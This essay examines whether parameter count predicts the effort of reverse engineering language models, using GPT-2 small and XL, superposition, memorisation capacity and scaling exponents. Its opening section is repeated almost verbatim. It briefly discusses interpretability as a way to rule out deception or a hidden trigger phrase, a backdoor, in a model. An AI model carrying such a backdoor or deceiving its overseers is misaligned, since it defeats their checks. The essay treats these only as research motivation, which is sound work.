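# Parameter count as a measure of the work needed to reverse engineer a language model

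## Parameters, parts and what it takes to explain a network

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Engineers choose its overall design, but they don't write the procedure it uses to make predictions. That procedure comes from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the procedure from the parameters. They call this reverse engineering, a term borrowed from programming, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

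Researchers have so far explained some small networks and some single behaviours of larger ones. They can only guess how much work a whole large model would take, and the easiest guess is to scale up the work for a small model by parameter count. How accurate that guess is depends on how parameters relate to the things a researcher has to explain.

### How a transformer is built

A parameter, or weight, is one number that training adjusts. Most parameters are in matrices, which are grids of numbers. The model multiplies a list of values by a matrix to get a new list. A matrix that turns a list of 768 values into a list of 3,072 has 768 × 3,072 parameters, or about 2.4 million. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers have studied for years, has 124 million parameters.

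Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one, its embedding. The length of that list is the model's width, which is 768 in GPT-2 small. The list then goes through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the model's depth, which is 12 in GPT-2 small. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. It does no processing itself, but it carries each layer's output to later layers. After the last layer, a matrix turns the list into a score for each possible next token.

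A layer has two halves, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention consists of heads, which move information between tokens. Some of a head's weights determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and others determine what it copies from them. The MLP consists of neurons, each of which works on one token at a time. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the token's list, suppresses the sum if it is negative, and otherwise adds a fixed pattern to the list in proportion to the sum.

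An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the model's width, d. Each of these 4d neurons has d input weights and d output weights, so the MLP has 8d² parameters. Attention usually has about 4d², which is why MLPs hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A layer's parameter count therefore grows with the square of the width, while its neuron count grows linearly.

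### Features, superposition and circuits

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that neurons and attention heads mostly don't have a single function. Single neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Attention heads can also have several unrelated functions, and some representations may span several layers.

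Researchers therefore look for another unit, the feature, which is a property of the input that a model represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. Activations are the values a network computes for a particular input, whereas the weights stay the same across inputs. A direction is a pattern across the activations. If "this text is in French" is a feature, the model represents it by adding some amount of the French pattern to its activations.

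The definition of a feature is not settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would include a mixture of "cat" and "car". The second, a property that humans understand, is too narrow because a network that predicts protein structure may well represent a chemical regularity that no chemist has described. They tentatively chose the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular. Anyone who estimates work by counting features faces the same difficulty in defining them.

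Models can also hold more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. The first feature adds 1 when present and the second subtracts 1, so 1 means only the first is present, −1 means only the second is, and 0 means neither is. The code fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the number is again 0. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, both occur with probability p², so sharing a number causes few errors when the features are rare. Two features that each occur in one in a thousand inputs occur together in one in a million.

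A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. So we can't infer the number of features in a model from its width or neuron count. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, can also occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two perpendicular features that a 45° rotation spreads over two neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the features are still perpendicular and two dimensions have room for both.

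A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that produces a given behaviour. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) describes the standard example. When a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, many models use two attention heads in different layers to raise the score of B as the next token. The earlier head adds information to each token's representation about which token came before it, so B's representation records that it followed A. The later head, called an induction head, uses this information to find B and copy it forward. Someone who studied only the earlier head would get its role wrong, because the behaviour depends on the connection between the two heads.

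An explanation like this is faithful to the extent that it reproduces the model's behaviour when run in its place. To test it, researchers can replace everything outside the circuit with average values and see whether the behaviour survives, then disable the circuit and see whether the behaviour disappears. Some tests are much stricter than others. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest measures the field can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. A replacement may also get the right outputs by a different route, so Shi and colleagues reserve the top grade of their six-level scale of evidence for explanations that correctly predict the effects of interventions they were not fitted to. Researchers have to explain more to pass a stricter test.

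### Why some researchers want a complete account

Completely reverse engineering a model means explaining everything it computes, not just one behaviour or output. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network includes being able to predict its behaviour from knowledge of its mechanisms, even on arbitrary inputs. That is a workable target, though the OpenAI team member concedes in the post that full understanding has no watertight definition.

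Much of what people want from interpretability requires less than reverse engineering a whole model. Chris Olah, a founding figure in the field who works at Anthropic, described some alternatives in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Researchers might understand only the part of a model that bears on whether it is currently being manipulative. Failing that, they might catch some problems some of the time, which would still give developers a chance to start over when a model would have been bad.

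A complete account of a model is useful for showing that something is absent from it. Suppose a developer wants to claim that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone. Tests can't establish this, because they cover a finite number of inputs and may miss the ones that lead to deception. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues proposed that if researchers could list every feature in a model, they could make statements about all of them, and so begin to show that certain kinds of circuit do not exist. The list would also help with "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody knew to look for. Olah (2023) repeated the idea in *Interpretability Dreams*. Machine learning ordinarily measures average performance on familiar data, whereas a safety claim of this kind concerns the worst case on unfamiliar data. He suggested that a complete set of features might provide something to enumerate,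 but called the plan "vague, highly speculative".

An explanation of nine tenths of a model does not show that the model has no harmful circuit, because one could be in the remaining tenth. The work needed to explain the whole model therefore matters separately from the work needed to explain a useful part of it.

One objection is that a list of features may leave something out. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* expresses doubt that checking features one by one is a good strategy unless a strong version of the feature picture is true. If part of what a model computes isn't made up of features, a researcher could check every feature on the list and still miss it. The other objection is that nobody could finish. A commenter on the OpenAI team member's post argued that AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than a human can hold. In the commenter's view, taking the questions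 one at a time doesn't help, because a fully reliable answer to any of them has to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that would overturn it. I have no easy reply to this if "complete" is read strictly.

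## Parameters, parts and what it takes to explain a network

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Engineers choose its overall design, but nobody writes the procedure it uses to make predictions. Training produces that procedure by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the predictions are good. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover the procedure from those numbers. Researchers call this reverse engineering, a term from programming, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to turning a compiled program into readable source code.

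Researchers have so far explained some small networks and some single behaviours of larger ones. They can only guess how much work a whole large model would take, and the easiest guess scales up the work needed for a small model by parameter count. Whether that guess is any good depends on how parameters relate to the things a researcher has to explain.

### How a transformer is built

A parameter, or weight, is a number that training adjusts. Most parameters are in matrices, grids of numbers that the model multiplies by one list of values to get another. A matrix that turns a list of 768 values into a list of 3,072 has 768 × 3,072 parameters, or about 2.4 million. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers have studied for years, has 124 million in total.

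Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one, its embedding. The length of that list is the model's width, 768 in GPT-2 small. The list then goes through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the model's depth, 12 in GPT-2 small. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream, which does no processing itself. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the list into a score for each possible next token.

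Each layer has an attention half, made of heads, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) half, made of neurons. Heads move information between tokens. Some of a head's weights determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and others determine what it copies from them. A neuron works on one token at a time. It takes a weighted sum of that token's list of values, suppresses the result if it is negative, and otherwise adds a fixed pattern back to the list in proportion to the result.

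An MLP in a transformer of width d typically has 4d neurons. Each neuron has d input weights and d output weights, so the MLP has 8d² parameters. The attention part of the layer usually has about 4d², so MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The number of parameters in a layer therefore grows with the square of the width, while the number of neurons grows linearly.

### Features, superposition and circuits

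*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that neurons and attention heads mostly don't have a single job each. Single neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Attention heads are polysemantic too, and some representations may span several layers.

Researchers therefore look for another unit, the feature, which is a property of the input that a model represents, usually as a direction in its activations. Activations are the values that pass through the network on a particular input, whereas the weights are the same for every input. A direction is a pattern across the activations. If "this text is in French" is a feature, the model represents it by adding some amount of the French pattern to its activations.

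The definition of a feature is not fully settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too loose because a mixture of "cat" and "car" would qualify. The second, a property that humans understand, is too narrow because a network that predicts protein structure may well represent some chemical regularity that no chemist has described. They tentatively chose the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular. Anyone who wants to estimate work by counting features faces the same problem of definition.

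Models can also hold more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case in which two features share a single number. Feature one adds 1 when present and feature two subtracts 1, so 1 means feature one, −1 means feature two, and 0 means neither. The code fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the number is again 0. If each feature appears independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², so rare features can share space with very few errors. Two features that each appear once in a thousand inputs appear together once in a million.

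A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n, so a model's width or neuron count doesn't give the number of its features. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles that a 45° rotation spreads over two neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features still don't overlap.

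A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that produces a given behaviour. A well-known example comes from the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues. When a text contains the pair A B and later A again, many models use two heads in different layers to raise the score of B as the next token. The earlier head adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of B records that A came before it. The later one, an induction head, uses this information to find B and copy it forward. Someone who studied the earlier head alone would misunderstand its role, which depends on its connection to the later head.

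An explanation like this is faithful to the extent that it reproduces the model's behaviour when run in its place. To test it, researchers can replace everything outside the circuit with average values and check that the behaviour survives, then disable the circuit and check that it disappears. Tests vary widely in strictness. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, the strongest measures the field can devise give every existing method a score of zero, so researchers use weaker ones. A replacement may also produce the right outputs through a different mechanism from the model's. For this reason, Shi and colleagues reserve the last of their six levels of evidence for explanations that correctly predict the effects of interventions they weren't fitted to. Researchers have to explain more to pass a stricter test.

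### Why some researchers want a complete account

Complete reverse engineering means explaining everything a model computes, not just one behaviour or output. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network can mean using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. That is a workable target, though nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, as *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* concedes.

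Much of what people want from interpretability requires less than reverse engineering a whole model. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team before co-founding Anthropic, described more limited goals. Researchers might understand only the parts of a model that bear on whether it is currently being manipulative. Failing that, they might catch some problems some of the time, which would still give developers a chance to start over instead of ending up with a bad model.

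A complete account of a network would help researchers show that something is absent from it. Suppose a developer wants to claim that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone. Tests can't establish this, because they cover a finite number of inputs and may miss the case that matters. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues proposed that if researchers could list every feature in a model, they could make statements about all of them, and so begin to show that certain kinds of circuit do not exist. The list would also help with "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody knew to look for. Olah (2023) repeated the idea in *Interpretability Dreams*. Machine learning ordinarily deals with average performance, while a safety claim of this kind concerns the worst case on unfamiliar data. A complete set of features might give researchers something to enumerate, but Olah called the plan "vague,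 highly speculative".

The work needed to explain a whole model matters separately from the work needed to explain a useful part of it, because an explanation that covers nine tenths of the model cannot rule out a harmful circuit in the remaining tenth.

Some people doubt that a list of features would fully explain a network. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, the writer doubts that checking features one by one is a good strategy unless a strong version of the feature hypothesis is true. If part of what a model computes does not take the form of features, a researcher could check every feature and still miss it. Others doubt that anyone could finish explaining a network. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that AI systems inherit much of the detail of the world, more than a human can keep in mind. The commenter thought that taking questions one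 at a time wouldn't help, because a perfect answer to any question has to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that would overturn it. This objection is hard to answer if the explanation must be strictly complete, so a forecast of the work has to assume some tolerance for error.

### The proportional rule

The proportional rule is the assumption that the work of complete reverse engineering grows in direct proportion to parameter count. Let E0 be the effort that GPT-2 small would take and N the number of parameters in some other model. Then

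work = E0 × N / 124 million

A model with 124 billion parameters would take a thousand times E0. A more general version raises the ratio to a power:

work = E0 × (N / 124 million)^a

Here a is the scaling exponent, which is 1 under the proportional rule. For the same model with 124 billion parameters, an exponent of ½ gives about 32 times E0, and an exponent of 2 gives a million times E0. Nobody has finished reverse engineering GPT-2 small or measured E0, so the rule can give only ratios.

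There is a reasonable argument for using parameter count to measure the work needed to reverse engineer a language model. Everything a model learned in training is in its parameters, so a complete explanation has to cover the effects of all of them. If each parameter did something unrelated to the rest, no explanation could be much shorter than the list of parameters. The argument weakens to the extent that parameters have redundant effects or follow a common pattern.

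In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah estimated that the largest circuit researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, millions of times as many. He did not conclude that the work would grow by the same factor. He thought large models might be easier to understand in some respects, and that recurring patterns might simplify the job by orders of magnitude.

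### What "work" can mean

E0 still has no unit. One candidate is the number of parts to explain, such as neurons, heads, features or other pieces a method produces. Features are the hardest to count. Olah noted that large language models have millions of neurons and probably many more features. Shi and colleagues report a result by Adler and Shavit that a network of width m and fixed depth can compute at most on the order of m²/log m tasks from a particular family of yes-or-no tasks, even though storing the answers takes far fewer dimensions. Since m² is roughly the number of weights between two layers of width m, this limit is not far below the parameter count. That lends the proportional rule some support, but a trained model may compute far fewer features than the limit allows. Olah also expects many features to fall into families, such as neurons that each respond to some token X in some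 language Y, so one description could cover a whole family.

Another measure of the work is the number of connections between parts, which can grow much faster than the number of parts. As Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021, the number of heads grows in proportion to depth, but the number of ways to chain two heads grows with the square of depth, and the number of ways to chain three grows with its cube. Any two layers can interact through the residual stream, however far apart they are. Most of these possible connections may do nothing important, so the number a researcher has to explain could be well below the number of parameters. Counting the important connections requires understanding the parts first, because a researcher usually can't interpret a weight without understanding what it connects.

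The remaining meaning is the hours or compute that each part or connection requires, which depends on the stage of the job. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing what the pieces do and validating the descriptions. Decomposition mostly takes compute. For a truly large model, Elhage and colleagues, in their toy-model paper, envisaged researchers having to factor a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens into something perhaps a thousand times larger. Validation requires running the model many times, and the compute per run rises with the number of parameters in use. In a mixture-of-experts model, that number is only a fraction of the total on any one token.

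Describing a network has mostly taken human hours, but that time could fall sharply. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a response to a funding call from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, says there is a very good chance that researchers could eventually automate the steps a person takes to understand a network, efficiently enough for the largest models. Olah also took automation seriously, but worried about relying on AI to audit the safety of AI. He had another reason to expect the work to shrink, because if the same features and circuits recur across models, a researcher who had finished GPT-2 small could reuse some of that work on a larger model.

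## GPT-2 small and the proportional estimate

The proportional rule divides by 124 million, the parameter count of GPT-2 small. That total combines parts of the model that do very different jobs.

### Where the parameters are

GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its token embedding has 768 parameters for each token, about 38.6 million in all. The much smaller position embedding has 768 parameters for each of the 1,024 positions a token can occupy. The remaining 85 million parameters are in the twelve layers, each of which has about 12 × 768², or 7.1 million.

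| Part of GPT-2 small | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 38.6 million | 31.0% |
| Position embedding | 0.8 million | 0.6% |
| Attention, all twelve layers | 28.3 million | 22.8% |
| MLPs, all twelve layers | 56.7 million | 45.5% |

The matrix that scores the possible next tokens adds nothing to the total, because GPT-2 reuses the token embedding for that step.

The token embedding, a lookup table, holds nearly a third of GPT-2 small's parameters, but it holds a tiny share in much larger models. The table grows only with vocabulary and width, while the layers grow with depth and the square of the width. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a width of 10,000 would have 2 billion parameters in its token embedding, or 0.2% of the total. If embeddings are much easier to explain than layers, a forecaster should compare only the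 layers of the two models. The trillion-parameter model has about 8,065 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small overall, but about 11,700 times as many in its layers.

### What researchers have explained so far

Researchers have explained a few behaviours of GPT-2 small, most of them only in part. The best-known explanation, published in 2022, describes a circuit that picks the right name to complete a certain kind of sentence. The circuit includes more than two dozen of the model's 144 attention heads. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points out that the researchers didn't try to explain the MLPs.

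Another behaviour is the "greater-than" task, in which the model has to continue a text with a number larger than an earlier one. The interpretability company Goodfire, in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, describes the mechanism as partially reverse-engineered. Its researchers studied the task with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that replaces the model's MLPs and uses only a few active features on each token. Their best transcoder had a token accuracy of 59%, which they considered consistent with earlier results from Anthropic.

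These results don't add up to a percentage of the model explained. A head that has a known role in one circuit may do other things on other texts, so researchers can't count its parameters as fully explained. No one has yet fully explained a language model this size. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests that better metrics could lead to an interpretable GPT-1, which has 117 million parameters.

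*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes the field's original project as a series of articles that tried to reverse engineer InceptionV1, an image classifier much smaller than GPT-2 small. The researchers recognised at the time that individual neurons responding to unrelated things were a major limitation.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many person-years have gone into reverse engineering GPT-2 small, or how many it would take to finish. Even the effort so far would be hard to count, because many people who worked on the model were testing methods, not trying to reverse engineer all of it.

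### Extrapolating to a trillion parameters

There is no measurement of E0, the work needed to reverse engineer GPT-2 small, so this example assumes it is 10 person-years. No evidence supports that figure over 1 or 1,000. The table shows the resulting estimate for a model with a trillion parameters under three values of the scaling exponent.

| Scaling exponent | Multiple of the work for GPT-2 small | Person-years, if GPT-2 small takes 10 |
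|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 90 | about 900 |
| 1 (proportional rule) | about 8,065 | about 80,650 |
| 1.5 | about 724,000 | about 7.2 million |

A team of 90 could do 900 person-years of work in a decade. Under the proportional rule, the work would take a thousand people 80 years, and with an exponent of 1.5 it would take a million people seven years.

The forecast depends more on the exponent than on E0. If GPT-2 small takes 100 person-years, every figure in the last column rises tenfold. At this size, raising the exponent by about 0.26 has the same effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 multiplies the total by 8,065, so the total would be very uncertain even if E0 were known exactly.

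To measure the exponent, researchers would have to fully reverse engineer at least two models of different sizes and compare the work. If a model ten times larger took three times as much work, the exponent would be log 3 / log 10, or about 0.48. Two models might not be enough, because the exponent could change as researchers reuse earlier work. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* predicts, for example, that an interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about making an interpretable GPT-2.

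A trillion-parameter model is 20 million times the size of the 50,000-parameter circuit that Olah mentioned in his 80,000 Hours interview.

He probably had in mind the circuit in InceptionV1 that builds curve-detecting neurons from simpler detectors for lines and edges. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains how this circuit works and uses the core ideas to set the weights of a new network by hand. The new network's curve neurons responded much as the originals did across a range of curvatures and orientations. Many of the original weights are repeats because the network has the same detector in several orientations. One description covers them all, so the explanation is much shorter than a list of the circuit's weights. If large models are equally repetitive, a ratio of 20 million greatly overstates the work left to do.

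### The argument from information

The best argument for the proportional rule is that everything a model has learned is in its weights, which can hold only so many bits. At 16 bits per weight, GPT-2 small takes up about 250 megabytes and a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes. A complete explanation must contain enough information to reproduce what the model does, so if training fills the available space, the length of the explanation must grow in proportion to the parameter count.

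In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much of the space a model can use. They trained hundreds of transformers, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, on data that included uniformly random sequences. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. As the researchers added data, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-2 small could hold about 56 megabytes and a trillion-parameter model about 450 gigabytes. If a book is a million characters at one byte each, that is about 56 books and 450,000 books respectively.

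Other experiments give different rates. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on artificial facts and found about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared a thousand times in training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues and found only about 0.8. The models in that study were tiny (the smallest could store roughly 4,900 bits), so the rate may not hold for large ones. At 0.8 bits per parameter, GPT-2 small would hold about 12 megabytes and the trillion-parameter model 100 gigabytes. The rates differ by more than a factor of four, but the rule depends only on capacity growing roughly in proportion to parameter count, as it did in each study.

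However, these figures are upper limits, because they show how much a model can hold when the data forces it to memorise. Ordinary text has patterns that a model can learn instead. Morris and colleagues found that once a model's capacity is full, it begins to generalise and memorises less. The limits also apply only to the length of an explanation, not to the work of finding one. A short explanation can take years to find, so the exponent could be above 1 even if the explanation grows slowly.

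Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott used the size of the weights to argue against mechanistic interpretability altogether in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Researchers want a description of a huge model that is detailed but short enough for a person to grasp. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, developers could probably have built a far simpler and more efficient model. They quote a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton similarly says that if simple rules could spot pedestrians in images, the problem would have been solved long ago.

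They anticipate the response that an explanation could keep the main features and drop the rest. They say that much of a model's complexity handles edge cases that no simple rule covers, and that risks often arise in those cases. A compressed explanation would leave those cases out.

I think they are right about the paragraph, but few researchers hope for an explanation that short. A kilobyte and a terabyte are nine orders of magnitude apart, and an explanation of a few gigabytes could be useful if people and software could search it. Their point about efficiency is also weaker than it looks, because developers keep finding smaller models that do the same work. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a claim that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on standard tests. The larger model evidently didn't need all of its parameters for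 those skills.

### Must an explanation include every fact?

One reply to the information argument is that an account of a model's mechanisms need not list every fact the model stores. An engineer can understand a database program without reading the rows in the database. Similarly, a researcher might explain how a model looks up the year a university was founded and leave the years in a table. If larger models use most of their extra parameters to store more facts, the number of mechanisms grows more slowly than the parameter count, and the exponent for explaining mechanisms is below 1.

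Li's paper gives some support for this split. He argues that a model can compress skills but not arbitrary facts. For example, if a university was founded between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 possible years, and storing the right one takes about 9 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that uses two or three parameters.

Across 100 open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026, he found that newer models were not measurably better at recalling obscure facts than older models of the same size. Their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose by about 2 percentage points a month at a fixed size. So developers are fitting more skill, but not more facts, into the same number of parameters. These scores don't show that newer models have fewer or simpler mechanisms, and a model with more tightly packed skills might be harder to explain.

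The reply fails when the stored content matters. Suppose a model behaves well until it sees a particular phrase, and the phrase is stored in the same way as any other fact. A researcher who understood how the model looks up facts but never read the facts would miss it. Showing that a model has no harmful behaviour therefore requires checking the facts too, and that work grows in proportion to their number. It might still take little effort, since a computer could do most of the checking. In that case the total work would have two parts, one for the mechanisms that grows slowly and one for the facts that grows proportionally but takes very little effort per fact.

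It also fails if a model doesn't separate mechanisms from facts. Two commenters disagreed about something close to this under Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues' *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023). Lucius Bushnaq imagined a model that draws animals on request. Its early layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw from those numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary, might find a "giraffe" feature in the later layers, and a larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe". But the drawing layers use only the fifty numbers, and with the right settings they could draw a unicorn even if the training data had none. Someone who understood the fifty numbers and the drawing procedure could explain how the model draws every animal.

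The commenter nostalgebraist replied that a language model is different because it does a huge number of tasks, roughly one at a time. The variables that describe a Latin sentence are useless for a computer program, so each task needs its own. Language models also recall very obscure facts that are irrelevant to almost every input. If larger models mostly add new tasks, the number of mechanisms grows along with the parameter count, and leaving out the facts doesn't save much work. The exponent could be well below 1 if larger models mostly reuse general variables, as in Bushnaq's example. Neither commenter counted the tasks or variables, so the exchange doesn't settle the exponent.

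### Models of undisclosed size

The rule also needs the larger model's parameter count, which developers of closed frontier models mostly don't publish. Releasing a model's weights reveals the count. The largest open model in Li's data, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 12,900 times as many as GPT-2 small.

Outsiders have had to guess the sizes of closed models. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, inferred them from the price and speed of each service. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, while the older GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30. Erdil used figures like these to estimate that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, though he warned that he could easily be off by a factor of 2. He put the original GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion. On those estimates, the proportional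 rule implies that GPT-4o would take a ninth as much work to reverse engineer as the original GPT-4.

Li tried to estimate a model's size from its accuracy on factual questions. He wrote 1,400 questions, from very easy to very obscure, and tested open models of known size on them. He then fitted a line relating accuracy to the logarithm of parameter count and used it to estimate a closed model's size from its score. In the first version of the paper, the estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 9.7 trillion parameters.

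Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's analysis and criticized it in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. Li's scoring took away points for wrong answers. He wrote that the score on each difficulty level could go below zero, but his code raised negative scores to zero. Small models guess wrongly more often than large ones, so this inflated their scores and distorted the line. Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, for example because several researchers shared the name in the question. With both problems corrected, their estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. They took the drop as evidence that the method was unreliable and didn't present the new figure as the true size. But they did confirm that accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of parameter count in open models, and that recall at a given size has not improved over time.

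Li accepted the criticism and wrote that he and his AI agent had produced the paper, code and dataset in about four days, without outside review. He tried other reasonable scoring choices and got estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. He concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

In the revised paper, Li removed the penalty for wrong answers, dropped 89 of the questions and reported ranges. The 90% range for GPT-5.5 is now 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. Only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than a trillion parameters, so the true uncertainty is larger. The method also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. It estimates 236 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.6 trillion for the older Opus 4.6, a difference Li attributes to refusals.

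Under the proportional rule, the range for GPT-5.5's parameter count implies that reverse engineering it would take 12,000 to 122,000 times as much work as reverse engineering GPT-2 small. With an exponent of 0.5 instead of 1, it would take 110 to 350 times as much.

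## GPT-2 XL: how width and depth change the count of parts

Two models with the same number of parameters can have very different numbers of neurons and heads, because width and depth affect those counts differently. GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the GPT-2 family, has 48 layers, a width of 1,600 and 25 heads per layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, a width of 768 and 12 heads per layer.

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Growth |
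|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 1.56 billion | 12.5 times |
| Neurons | 36,864 | 307,200 | 8.3 times |
| Heads | 144 | 1,200 | 8.3 times |
| Pairs of heads in different layers | 9,504 | 705,000 | 74 times |

Pairs of heads matter because a head can use what heads in earlier layers added to the residual stream, as an induction head does. Heads in the same layer can't use each other's output, so the count doesn't include those pairs. GPT-2 XL has 48 × 47 / 2 = 1,128 pairs of layers, each with 25 × 25 = 625 pairs of heads, for a total of 705,000 pairs of heads.

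Under the proportional rule, GPT-2 XL would take 12.5 times as much work as GPT-2 small. If the work consisted of explaining neurons, and each neuron took the same effort, it would take 8.3 times as much, a scaling exponent of 0.84. If the work consisted of checking pairs of heads, it would take 74 times as much, an exponent of 1.70.

### Rules for width and depth

Let L be a model's depth and d its width. Each layer has about 12d² parameters and 4d neurons. Heads in both models handle 64 values each, so a layer has d/64 heads. This gives three formulas:

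layer parameters = 12 × L × d²

neurons = 4 × L × d

pairs of heads in different layers = L(L − 1)/2 × (d/64)²

The number of parameters grows as depth × width², and the number of neurons as depth × width. Pairs of heads and pairs of neurons both grow roughly as depth² × width², because a layer of width d has d/64 heads and 4d neurons.

Doubling a model's width without changing its depth gives its layers four times as many parameters but only twice as many neurons. If neurons are the parts to explain, the work grows as the square root of parameter count (an exponent of ½), so parameter count overstates the growth. The number of pairs of heads also quadruples, so if the work is in explaining those pairs, it grows roughly in proportion to parameter count.

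If the developer doubles the depth instead, parameters and neurons both double, so the proportional rule works for neurons. But the number of pairs of neurons roughly quadruples, growing with about the square of parameter count, so parameter count understates the work if interactions matter. The number of longer chains of parts grows faster still, and in the worst case the number of cases to check grows exponentially with depth.

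GPT-2 XL is 4 times as deep and 2.1 times as wide as GPT-2 small, so its exponents fall between these extremes. The embedding table also affects the exponents, because it limits the growth in total parameters to 12.5 times, while the parameters in the layers grow 17.4 times.

A model can have more possible interactions between neurons than parameters. GPT-2 small has about 623 million pairs of neurons in different layers, or five per parameter, and GPT-2 XL has about 46 billion, or thirty per parameter. The direct effect of one neuron on a later one depends on the earlier neuron's output weights and the later neuron's input weights, so the model's parameters determine the strengths of all these connections. A researcher might have to check many of them, but the explanation wouldn't have to contain 46 billion independent facts.

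### The same weights in three shapes

The next table divides the 85 million layer parameters of GPT-2 small among fewer, wider layers and among more, narrower ones, with 64 values in every attention head.

| Layers | Width | Neurons | Heads | Pairs of heads in different layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,536 | 18,432 | 72 | 1,728 |
| 12 (GPT-2 small) | 768 | 36,864 | 144 | 9,504 |
| 48 | 384 | 73,728 | 288 | 40,608 |

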